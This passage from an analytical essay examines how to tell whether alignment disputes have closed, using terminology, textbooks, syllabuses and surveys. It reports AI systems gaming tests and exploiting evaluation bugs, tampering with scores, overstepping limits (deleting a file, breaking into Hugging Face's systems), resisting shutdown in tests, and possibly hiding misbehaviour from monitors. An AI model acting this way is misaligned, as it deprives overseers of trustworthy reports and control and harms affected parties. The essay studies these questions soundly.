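- An AI system is aligned if, in the setting where people use it, it does not create or worsen harmful social trends.
- An AI system is aligned if it does not work towards outcomes that people don't want, above all a takeover.

Other papers find the same problem with related terms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds no agreed meaning for "value alignment" and notes that authors often leave "values" undefined. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a user's "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have approved of. People can easily decide afterwards which one they meant. Two researchers can therefore agree that a model was misaligned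 but mean different failures.

Researchers can all say that they want aligned AI and still disagree about what counts as progress towards it. Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that chat models invent, is plainly progress on alignment in the first two senses. But some researchers who worry about takeover might object, according to Jha and colleagues, because the same change makes a system more capable, and a more capable system with bad goals could hide them better.

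Suppose 100 papers discuss whether training on human feedback aligns chat models. In 80 of them, "aligned" means that the model follows instructions, and all 80 answer yes. The other 20 ask whether the training removes harmful goals; ten answer yes and ten answer no. An analyst who ignores this difference in meaning finds 90% agreement. If the first group grows to 480 papers and the second stays at 20, agreement rises to 98% (490 of 500), although researchers are still equally divided on the question about goals. These numbers are invented, but a popular product could plausibly increase the first group in a similar way.

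Jha and colleagues think the disagreement behind the word is partly about facts. They argue that since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who prefer another sense of the word must find a takeover implausible. This doesn't follow, because a researcher can also think that the danger is real but that it is too early to work on it. Many respondents may have thought this when AI Impacts asked about Russell's argument.

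They also respond to the objection that they provide no keyword counts, citation analysis or surveys, arguing that a researcher has to separate the meanings before counting them. That is the right order, but it leaves the size of the change unmeasured. Readers could measure it by taking a random sample of papers from each year since 2016 and labelling which of the three senses of "alignment" each one uses. Having two people label every paper would also show how often the sense is unclear.

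### One problem under two names

"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are competing names for behaviour that earns a system a high score in a way its designers did not want. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) treats them as related concepts. It traces "reward hacking" to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and credits Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who published a catalogue of cases in 2020, with the most comprehensive treatment of "specification gaming".

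Other papers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats them as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for a finished model exploiting flaws in a task. A researcher could accept that the first happens and doubt the second, and a reader who treats the terms as synonyms would not notice the difference.

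Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of the two names. In the invented counts below, researchers gradually switch from one name to the other while still disputing a claim about the problem.

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that use "specification gaming" | 40 | 8 |
| Of these, papers that dispute the claim | 10 | 2 |
| Papers that use "reward hacking" | 10 | 72 |
| Of these, papers that dispute the claim | 2 | 18 |
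| Disputing papers under either name | 12 | 20 |

The total number of disputing papers rose from 12 to 20, but anyone who searched only for "specification gaming" would see it fall from ten to two and might conclude that the dispute was dying. The share of disputing papers would be a safer measure here, since it is about 25% in both years under either term. But it would be misleading if doubters and believers switched terms at different speeds.

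Shared references can partly make up for differences in terminology. *AI Finds A Way* and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) prefer different names for the problem, but both cite Krakovna's catalogue, so an analyst could use it to collect papers under either name. Authors still cite the catalogue even where they treat the problem as routine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to training systems by reward, cites it in a passage that calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue". At least the claim that reward hacking occurs is therefore close to the taken-for-granted end of Latour and Woolgar's scale.

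The remedy works less well for older names. Before "alignment" caught on, Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, often in essays and online posts with few formal references. A search for those words would probably make the argument appear to fade during the 2010s, although much of it continued under the new name. To connect the two sets of terms, an analyst would need to know the history or ask someone who was there.

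## What do textbooks and course syllabuses show?

Once researchers take a claim for granted, somebody usually starts teaching it to newcomers as settled. In "The Invisibility of Revolutions", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1996) explains that scientists rewrite their textbooks after the accepted view in their field changes, and leave out the change. Textbooks begin, he writes, by "truncating the scientist's sense of his discipline's history" (quoted in LitCharts' study guide to the book). Students meet a few old heroes, whose work seems to lead straight to the current view. Later historians have doubted that science changes as abruptly as Kuhn claimed, but his point about textbooks doesn't depend on that.

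If Kuhn is right, a claim enters textbooks late in a dispute, because authors wait until it seems safe to teach. Textbooks are also a poor source on how the dispute ended, or whether there was one.

Kuhn also thought that scientists come to rely on textbooks when their field gets its first shared framework, according to an outline of his argument in *Thomas Kuhn's Critics*. Alignment researchers have written only a few textbooks, and most courses teach from lists of original papers and forum posts. Course organisers revise these lists much more often than authors revise books, so the lists are useful for following changes. But an organiser who assigns a reading doesn't necessarily agree with it.

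### Grading how a text presents a claim

An analyst can compare teaching materials by choosing one wording of a claim and grading how each text presents it. These invented examples use the claim that sufficiently capable AI systems will try to gain power.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | A chapter on planning never mentions the possibility. |
| One party's view | "Bostrom argues that capable systems will seek power." |
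| Open question | "Researchers disagree about whether capable systems will seek power." |
| Stated as fact | "Because capable systems seek power, engineers must restrict what they can reach." |

A longer study would need a fifth grade for texts that state that the claim is wrong, since a dispute can also close with the claim being rejected. "Absent" is the hardest grade to interpret because the author may have rejected the claim, never heard of it, or considered it outside the book's subject.

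Two claims are enough to test the scheme. The first is an existence claim, usually called goal misspecification, that people often give AI systems objectives that don't capture what they want and that the systems exploit the difference. The second, the power-seeking claim, is a forecast about future systems, and many claims about severity depend on it.

### Two editions of one textbook

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* first came out in 1995. Five Books, a book recommendation site, describes it as one of the top-ranked AI textbooks in the Open Syllabus Project, which collects course syllabuses.

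In the third edition of their textbook (2009), Russell and Norvig presented power-seeking as other people's idea, in a passage quoted in *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011). They wrote that Omohundro "hypothesizes" that even a harmless-looking chess program could be a danger to society. They also wrote that Marvin Minsky had suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. This treatment fits the "one party's view" grade, although Russell and Norvig themselves concluded that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards.

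The first chapter of the fourth edition, published in April 2020, uses the chess program again but doesn't mention Omohundro. Russell and Norvig now say in their own words that a machine whose only objective is to win might blackmail its opponent or take over extra computing power, and that this would follow logically from the objective. The claim has moved to "stated as fact", at least for a hypothetical machine.

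The 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* warned near the end that it is hard to give an AI system the right objective, and came close to presenting this as the authors' own view. The 2020 edition moved the warning to the opening chapter and used it to question the usual way of building AI, in which people supply a fully specified objective. It calls this approach the standard model and says this is "probably not the right model in the long run". *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem* (2020), a LessWrong post, welcomes the change from surveying what various scholars had said to speaking in the authors' own voice. That describes the textbook's treatment of power-seeking well, but its treatment of misspecification mostly became more prominent.

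The fourth edition is good evidence of what its authors think and of what very many students now read in their first week. It is much weaker evidence that other AI researchers had accepted these claims by 2020, because Russell is one of the main parties to the dispute. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he argues that the standard model will become "progressively untenable" and proposes his own replacement, in which machines are uncertain about what people want. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy gave him more than $5.5 million for a research centre to work on the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*.

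Russell's textbook and the AI Impacts surveys are not independent either, since the surveys ask about his argument and some respondents probably learned AI from the book.

Books also lag behind changes in opinion. Eleven years passed between the third and fourth editions, so a change at a random moment in that gap would have taken five and a half years on average to appear in print. The fourth edition also came out before the chat models that most alignment experiments now use.

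### One course in five versions

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, designed the course AGI Safety Fundamentals, which a group in Cambridge ran in 2021 for about 150 participants. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, later took it over. Old versions are still online, so we can see what each cohort had to read.

In *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo (2021) stated misspecification as fact, writing that it is difficult to create reward functions that specify the desired outcomes of complex tasks. He attributed the claim about power-seeking to one source, writing "Bostrom (2014) argues". A former participant commented that the required readings for that week took it for granted that AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had not considered that AGI might lack such goals until an earlier version of the course included a text on the question. Ngo agreed that this mattered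 and swapped in a report by Joe Carlsmith, who gives reasons for expecting AGI to have such goals.

The next version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* from 2022, is hard to grade. The phrase "Bostrom argues" is still there, but it now appears in answer to the question "Why is it likely that agents will generalize their goals in undesirable ways?", which assumes that they probably will. Among the optional readings, Ngo describes a paper by Turner and colleagues as "proving that many agents converge to power-seeking". Their theorem is about systems that are optimal for their rewards, and a trained system may not be. Ngo also asked participants to discuss whether a system that cares only about the near future would still want power, which treats part of the claim as open. The same syllabus would therefore get three different grades for one claim. An analyst would have to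 decide beforehand which part of a syllabus counts, or grade every passage and publish the whole distribution of grades.

The table below follows seven readings through Ngo's two lists and three later ones. These are BlueDot's 2023 units on reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, the unit *What is AI alignment?* from the course that replaced them in 2024, and the introductory unit of the Technical AI Safety course that BlueDot offers in 2026. A dash means that the reading is not on the list for that part of the course. (Ngo's 2021 post gives only the core readings.)

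| Reading | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | From 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and others, catalogue of specification gaming | Core | Core | Core | Optional | – |
| Bostrom, chapter from *Superintelligence* | Core | Core | – | Optional | – |
| Hubinger and others, *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Core | Optional | Optional | Optional | – |
| Carlsmith, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* | Core | Optional | Optional | Optional | – |
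| Turner and others, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* | – | Optional | Core | Optional | – |
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | Core | Core | Core | Optional | Optional |
| Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | – | Optional | – | Core | Core |

Moving a reading to the optional list comes close to dropping it. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that it was rare for more than 20 participants to read any given optional text.

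The readings on misspecification changed in a way that fits a settled claim that the problem exists. In 2026 the organisers replaced the catalogue, which describes misbehaviour mostly in games and simulations, with a newer introduction with a similar title and a piece called *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The claim stayed the same, but the evidence now came from more recent systems. Similarly, in 2022 Ngo updated the reading on the idea that a system can learn the wrong goal even from the right reward, replacing a theoretical paper by Hubinger and colleagues with an experimental one by Langosco and colleagues. He wrote that each team "argue" that this might happen, so a search for hedges would have missed the change in the evidence.

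None of the texts by Bostrom, Carlsmith and Turner's team was core reading after 2023, so the power-seeking arguments appear to be fading. The organisers could have become less convinced by them, but there are at least two more mundane explanations. BlueDot now strongly recommends that people take its AGI strategy course first, so the arguments may have moved there. The organisers also choose texts partly by how much participants like them, which may favour other resources over a 25-minute philosophy chapter. According to Jones, videos scored 4.5 out of 5 on average in 2024, and core resources overall scored about 4.35.

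Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is an even better example of how little a topic's absence from a syllabus proves. It had two core readings in 2021 and its own unit, with seven, in 2023. BlueDot dropped the unit in 2024 and replaced it with other material, including a new session on robustness, unlearning and control that participants had asked for. Nobody had refuted the work in the meantime. In Beauchamp's terms this would be natural death at most, and only within one course, since researchers elsewhere continued it.

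The share of readings that are forum posts depends on whether texts that also appeared elsewhere are counted. The 2021 course had 28 core readings after the introductory week, and three of them were essentially forum posts: Ngo's own *AGI safety from first principles*, Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Hubinger's account of another researcher's views. At least three more appeared both on the Alignment Forum and elsewhere: two parts of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is also a paper, and *Embedded Agents*, for which BlueDot's podcast gives MIRI's website as the source. Forum posts therefore made up 11% of the core readings without these texts and at least 21% with them. Someone who built a reading list from a citation index would have missed *What failure looks like*, the only text in the table that was core in each of the first three versions apart from the catalogue.

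### Who writes the courses

Most people who write alignment courses and textbooks already think the problem is serious. BlueDot describes its purpose as building "the workforce that protects humanity", and says it runs a talent pipeline and not just a course. *Self study*, a directory of learning materials, credits the AI Safety Atlas to the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, and *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote the book. It has a free online course to go with it.

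People who are persuaded that misalignment is a serious problem can still attribute or qualify claims when they teach it. The AGI chapter of *AI Safety 101*, a draft of what became the Atlas, credits MIRI with four assumptions about machine intelligence, including that it won't benefit humanity by default. *The Need For Work On Technical AI Alignment*, which explains why the organisers of AI Safety Fundamentals run their courses, describes misaligned systems as "plausibly even causing an existential catastrophe". But such materials are unlikely to state as fact that misalignment is a minor engineering problem, because the organisers would have little reason to run the course if they believed that.

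The spring 2026 curriculum from MIT AI Alignment is an example of a conclusion written into a lesson plan. By the end of a week on getting the training objective right, participants should be able to describe "major failure modes", including specification gaming. This wording treats the existence claim as fact. They should also be able to "evaluate" how training on human feedback can "somewhat improve alignment while still leaving important gaps". A participant who found no important gaps would apparently not meet that learning objective. I think the conclusion is right, but its inclusion in the curriculum is not evidence for it.

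Courses also copy each other, with permission. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes (2026) invites anyone to teach BlueDot's curricula. TAISI, in Toronto, described its autumn 2025 reading list as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* was adapted from the original Cambridge syllabus.

Suppose an analyst collects twelve syllabuses, eight of them copies or versions of BlueDot's, and finds a certain reading in those eight and one other, or 75% of the sample. If BlueDot drops the reading and the copies follow, the share falls to 8%, which could be mistaken for a change of opinion across the field. If the analyst counts the eight as one syllabus, the share falls from two in five to one in five. That is still a large drop, but it is plainly the result of one organisation's decision. Analysts should therefore check where each syllabus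 came from before counting them.

Funding can create the same kind of dependence. Open Philanthropy paid for Russell's centre, and one of the 28 core readings in the 2021 course was *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, the funder's account of its own grants. Neither is improper, but if one funder supports the research, the people who teach it and some of the reading, agreement among the three is weaker evidence that a dispute has closed.

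### Readings that teachers assign to be argued with

Including a reading on a syllabus doesn't show that the teacher agrees with it. In a more advanced BlueDot unit, *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, participants read Yudkowsky's very pessimistic "AGI Ruin" and then Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". This pairing is better evidence that the organisers regard the dispute as open than that they accept Yudkowsky's argument.

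The 2026 course has another such pair, on a narrower claim. The core readings for *Detecting danger* include *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* and *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which is about why some models resist being shut down in tests. One explanation is that the models want to keep running. The other is that the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. So the course teaches reward hacking as a fact but still treats the existence of self-preservation in current models as a question for discussion.

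Discussion exercises are a less reliable sign of openness. Jones reports that when BlueDot asked trial groups to vote on statements, they "agreed probably too much", so the team looked for more controversial ones. Teachers who want a lively session will choose statements that divide the group, so an analyst who graded these exercises would find a great deal of disagreement that the organisers had deliberately sought.

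### What general textbooks would correct

General machine-learning textbooks would help with two of these problems. Most of their authors did not enter the field because they were worried about AI, and few depend on the funders who support alignment courses. If several of these authors who had no part in the dispute started to state misspecification as fact, that would be better evidence of closure than any number of alignment syllabuses. One sign that this is happening is that the 2026 introduction to deep reinforcement learning, a general text, calls reward hacking a practical daily issue. Russell and Norvig's book is also general, but it shouldn't count as an outside opinion because Russell is a party to the dispute.

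The comparison would also largely avoid the problem of readings that teachers assign so they can criticise them, because textbook authors mostly explain things in their own words. It would probably make the lag worse, though, since textbooks change more slowly than syllabuses, which can change every few months.

It would also produce many more "absent" grades. An author who leaves power-seeking out of a book on machine learning may think the idea is nonsense, or may just think it belongs in a different book. Comparing successive editions helps a little, because a claim that was removed is more informative than one that was never there. For other omissions, asking the authors why they left the claim out would probably be quicker.

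## What do the indicators together say about one claim?

The claim that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives has turned up in surveys, textbooks and courses, so it is a good one on which to try all the indicators together. People use it to mean at least three things:

- The existence claim is that AI systems sometimes exploit flaws in the objectives people give them.
- The prevalence claim is that today's leading models do this commonly.
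- The severity claim is that the same behaviour will lead to catastrophe in more capable systems.

Prevalence needs to be considered separately because a researcher can accept that the behaviour occurs but think it is rare. The prevalence claim can also become true or false whenever a company releases a new model.

### From paperclips to a catalogue

The severity claim came before any good evidence that the problem existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they can't easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they want. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, starts its short history with a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its goal is to make paperclips.

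"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, applied the idea to ordinary machine learning. It listed reward hacking among five practical research problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. If engineers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.

Researchers then collected and built examples. In 2017 a team at DeepMind published a set of small games in which the score an agent receives can differ from a hidden measure of what the designers want. Krakovna's 2020 catalogue of specification gaming includes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

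One such case is enough to support the existence claim, but a catalogue of any length can't support the prevalence claim, because it lists only the systems that misbehaved.

Later experiments varied how hard a system optimises. As Phan and colleagues summarise them, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in four domains that stronger optimisation can raise the measured reward while performance on the real objective falls. Gao and colleagues (2023) similarly found that optimising too hard against one reward model gave worse results according to a stronger one. The reward model claim therefore has experimental support, although a model rather than a person judged the results in that experiment.

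### How common is it in leading models?

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half its attempts. It defines cheating as trying to improve a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. For example, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software, and Sol's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

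| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

By the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating as success would make Sol's time horizon 24 times as long. METR does not regard any of these measurements as robust.

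The report is stronger evidence that models cheat than of how often they do. METR already had a standard rule for scoring cheating, which it would hardly need if its staff still doubted that models cheat. But METR says prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

Other tests give very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks with tools and recorded how often they exploited a flaw. Phan and colleagues planted shortcuts in their tasks. In one, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is fine, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026. It covers 25 scenarios, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In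 one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

| Test | What it counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Exploits in tasks that use tools | 0% | 13.9% |
| Phan and colleagues | Mostly attempts to use a shortcut, averaged over ten kinds of task | 11% | 78% |
| Gray Swan, as reported by Faisal | Tampering with the score, self-defeating shortcuts and overstepped limits | 0.8% | 62.8% |

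The tests covered different models, which explains part of the spread. But three models appear in both of the last two rows, and their rates differ between the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% in CheatBench and 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 75% and 62.8%, and Grok 4.7 scored 78% and 50.9%, so Grok scored higher than Gemini in CheatBench but lower in Gray Swan's test.

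A model's average cheating rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. GPT-6 Sol's overall rate in CheatBench was 72%, but it never cheated in the software engineering tasks and always did in four other categories. Someone who uses it only to fix code and someone who uses it to write fiction could reasonably disagree about whether it commonly cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 text games, likewise found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting does not predict its behavior in another.

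Small changes to the set-up also affect how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues reworded a chess task so that it asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. When they replaced Meta's own agent software with a general-purpose one, the cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42% to 97%. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating, but not reliably.

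All these tests invite cheating in some way. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of 464 successful runs on Cybench, a set of computer security problems without planted shortcuts. Sixteen of them (3.4%) succeeded by finding published solutions or overwriting tests. That is much closer to a rate for ordinary testing, but it leaves out failed attempts to cheat.

Counts of attempts to cheat may also include honest work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models, none of them from OpenAI, 20 hard programming tasks with the answers removed and the internet blocked. Nearly every model looked for answers anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. But the most serious of the study's three categories includes commands that list installed software, and one task was to repair a program that couldn't link to an installed library. An honest engineer might well run the same commands to make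 that repair.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how safety evaluations fail, advises against pooling reward-hacking rates from different tests into one figure. I think that is right. The prevalence claim as it stands has no single answer, so a survey question about it would have to specify a model, a kind of task and a rule for what counts as reward hacking.

### What developers have reported

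The companies that train these models have also published evidence. In late 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking can spread into sabotage and deceit (Bordoloi, 2025, *The Cheating Machine*). In August 2026 Anthropic said it had rolled back a training run. Phan and colleagues report that the agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned and to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. OpenAI said reward gaming was a contributing factor when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

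OpenAI has also reported improvement. In a simulation it ran on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, the later GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The company warns that a model's awareness that it is being tested limits what such results show about its behaviour elsewhere.

Fewer flags are also hard to interpret because the monitors may be catching a smaller share of the misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitors catch 80% of those cases, so they flag 1.6% of tasks. If they flag only 0.8% of tasks for the next model, it may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave just as often but hide it better, so that the monitors catch only 40% of cases.

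METR made this argument before Astra came out. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. A falling rate would therefore count against the prevalence claim on most readings, but could count for or against the severity claim.

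### The combined table

The evidence so far is about what AI systems do, while the indicators measure whether researchers still dispute it. In the table below, "closed" means the indicator suggests that the dispute has ended in the group it covers, "open" means it shows continuing disagreement, and "not measured" means nobody seems to have applied it to this version of the claim.

| Claim | Surveys of AI researchers | Surveys of specialists | Citation structure | Wording | Teaching |
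|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Closed: Grace and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Closed: course lists by Ngo, BlueDot and MIT AI Alignment |
| Prevalence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Severity | Open: Grace and colleagues | Open: Bensinger's 2021 survey, Clarke and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Open: BlueDot's paired readings |

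Ten of the 15 cells are empty, and both "closed" marks are weaker than they look. The mark for AI researchers comes from the question on Russell's argument. Only 5% dismissed it as not a real problem in 2023, but the argument contains more than the existence claim. The mark for teaching comes from courses whose organisers mostly believed the claim before they started. The evidence is also not independent of the teaching, because the Center for AI Safety built CheatBench and produces a textbook and a course.

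I left the wording column empty because nobody has compared samples of papers from each year. Several papers and a general textbook state reward hacking as fact, but these are a few passages that happened to turn up.

On severity, the surveys don't ask specifically about badly specified objectives, so the "open" marks are for the nearest questions. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 51% of those asked about extinction through loss of control gave it at least a 10% chance. Specialists' estimates vary even more. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting. The median for the existential risk experts was about twelve times that for the forecasters, which is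 hard to describe as closure.

### Why the rows differ

The specialists' cell for existence is probably empty because a team that can reach only 75 or so alignment researchers won't use a question on something it expects all of them to accept. This is reasonable, but it means there is no figure for specialists on the claim people most often call settled.

The prevalence row is empty for a different reason. Good evidence on leading models is recent, and by the time a survey was published, its question might be about models that nobody uses any more. The people with the most relevant data are also hard to reach. Of the 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, nine worked for a company building the most advanced AI. Researchers elsewhere have to rely on published tests, which differ in the ways described above.

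The severity claim is a forecast, so no experiment today can close the dispute over it the way the flipped block helped close the dispute over existence.

### How agreement on existence becomes agreement on severity

A phrase such as "a real problem" can refer to any of the three claims, and studies tend to make these claims close together. Phan and colleagues measure cheating on tests and say in the same paper that such behaviour could pose increasingly serious risks as agents become more capable. Someone looking for a citation for the risk will find a paper whose measurements are of the cheating.

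News reports also remove disagreement, by presenting a median as a shared belief. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines after AI Impacts published its 2023 results were all variations of the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was a median. On the question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, about 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance.

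A little probability shows how far the existence claim can support the severity claim. Exploited objectives can't cause a catastrophe if no system ever exploits one, so

P(severity) = P(existence) × P(severity, given existence).

Someone who is 95% sure of existence and gives severity a 5% chance must put the chance of severity given existence at 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. A perfect demonstration of existence would therefore raise their estimate for severity from 5% to 5.3%, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not raise it further.

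This arithmetic assumes that the demonstration doesn't change the last factor, and some evidence bears on that assumption. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rewarding simple forms of gaming led models to tamper with their own rewards. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which training on deliberately flawed tasks produced agents that attacked other organisations' systems in simulations. If small cheats reliably grow into large ones, existence and severity are more closely connected than the arithmetic assumes. However, the 2026 experiment used tasks chosen to teach cheating, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would in normal training.

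### What moved opinion?

AI researchers took Russell's argument more seriously in 2022 than in 2016, and the share who wanted more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Researchers might have responded to evidence, or seen the behaviour he describes in systems they used. Or they might not have changed their minds, and the shift came from new people with different views joining the field.

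We can put a rough limit on the effect of newcomers. The median respondent in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had worked in their area of AI for five years, so we assume that 60% had entered the field since 2016. If 49% of the other respondents still wanted more safety research, then 84% of the newcomers, 35 percentage points more, must have wanted it for the overall figure to reach 70% (0.4 × 49% + 0.6 × 84% ≈ 70%).

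The published breakdown by seniority covers a different question, on which the gap is much smaller. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 54.4% of those with five or more years in their field and 48% of those with 20 or more. If about half the respondents had at least five years, the figure for the newer half was roughly 61%, seven points higher than for the others. Newcomers seem more worried, but they can't account for most of the rise unless they differ from the others far more about research priorities than about catastrophe.

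Seeing the behaviour in everyday systems doesn't explain the early rise very well either, because most of the rise came before the summer of 2022 and ChatGPT came out that November. Some researchers may have had recommendation systems in mind, which can learn to maximise clicks instead of showing people what they want to read. The catalogue and the experiments by Pan's team appeared early enough to have an effect. But according to Field's survey, many AI researchers hadn't come across the main arguments about alignment even in 2025, so we can't assume they had read this literature. The question about safety research also covers much more than badly specified objectives.

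Nobody knows how the recent evidence affected researchers' opinions. The latest AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, before METR's findings on Sol, the Hugging Face attack and CheatBench. The available accounts are anecdotal. Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench team, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that recent incidents had made things "feel more urgent", and that models learning to evade their monitors had been a mainly theoretical problem until recently. He was already working on AI safety, so the incidents seem to have changed his priorities more than his beliefs.

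A panel that questions the same people repeatedly could distinguish between the three explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs one with more than 300 experts, and could ask them separate questions about existence, prevalence and severity. If newcomers drive the change, existing members' answers will stay the same while people who join later answer differently. If evidence drives it, opinions should shift after a major study appears, mostly among people who have read it. If experience with AI agents drives it, opinions should shift among people who use them at work, whether or not they follow the research.

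A panel of that size is large enough for the last comparison. Suppose 150 members use agents daily and 150 don't, about half of each group accept a claim, and members' answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference between the groups' changes is 3.7 percentage points, so the panel could detect a difference of about seven points. A randomized experiment would be a more direct test. The institute could show some members a summary of CheatBench, others an account of the Hugging Face attack and the rest neither, and then ask everyone the same questions.

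A question to the panel about reward hacking should fix the scoring rule before anyone answers. In response to an existing question in spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year a model would complete 3.4-hour tasks on METR's benchmark 80% of the time, up from 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened. If the best model then cheats as much as Sol did, whether that prediction comes true could depend on how METR scores the cheating.
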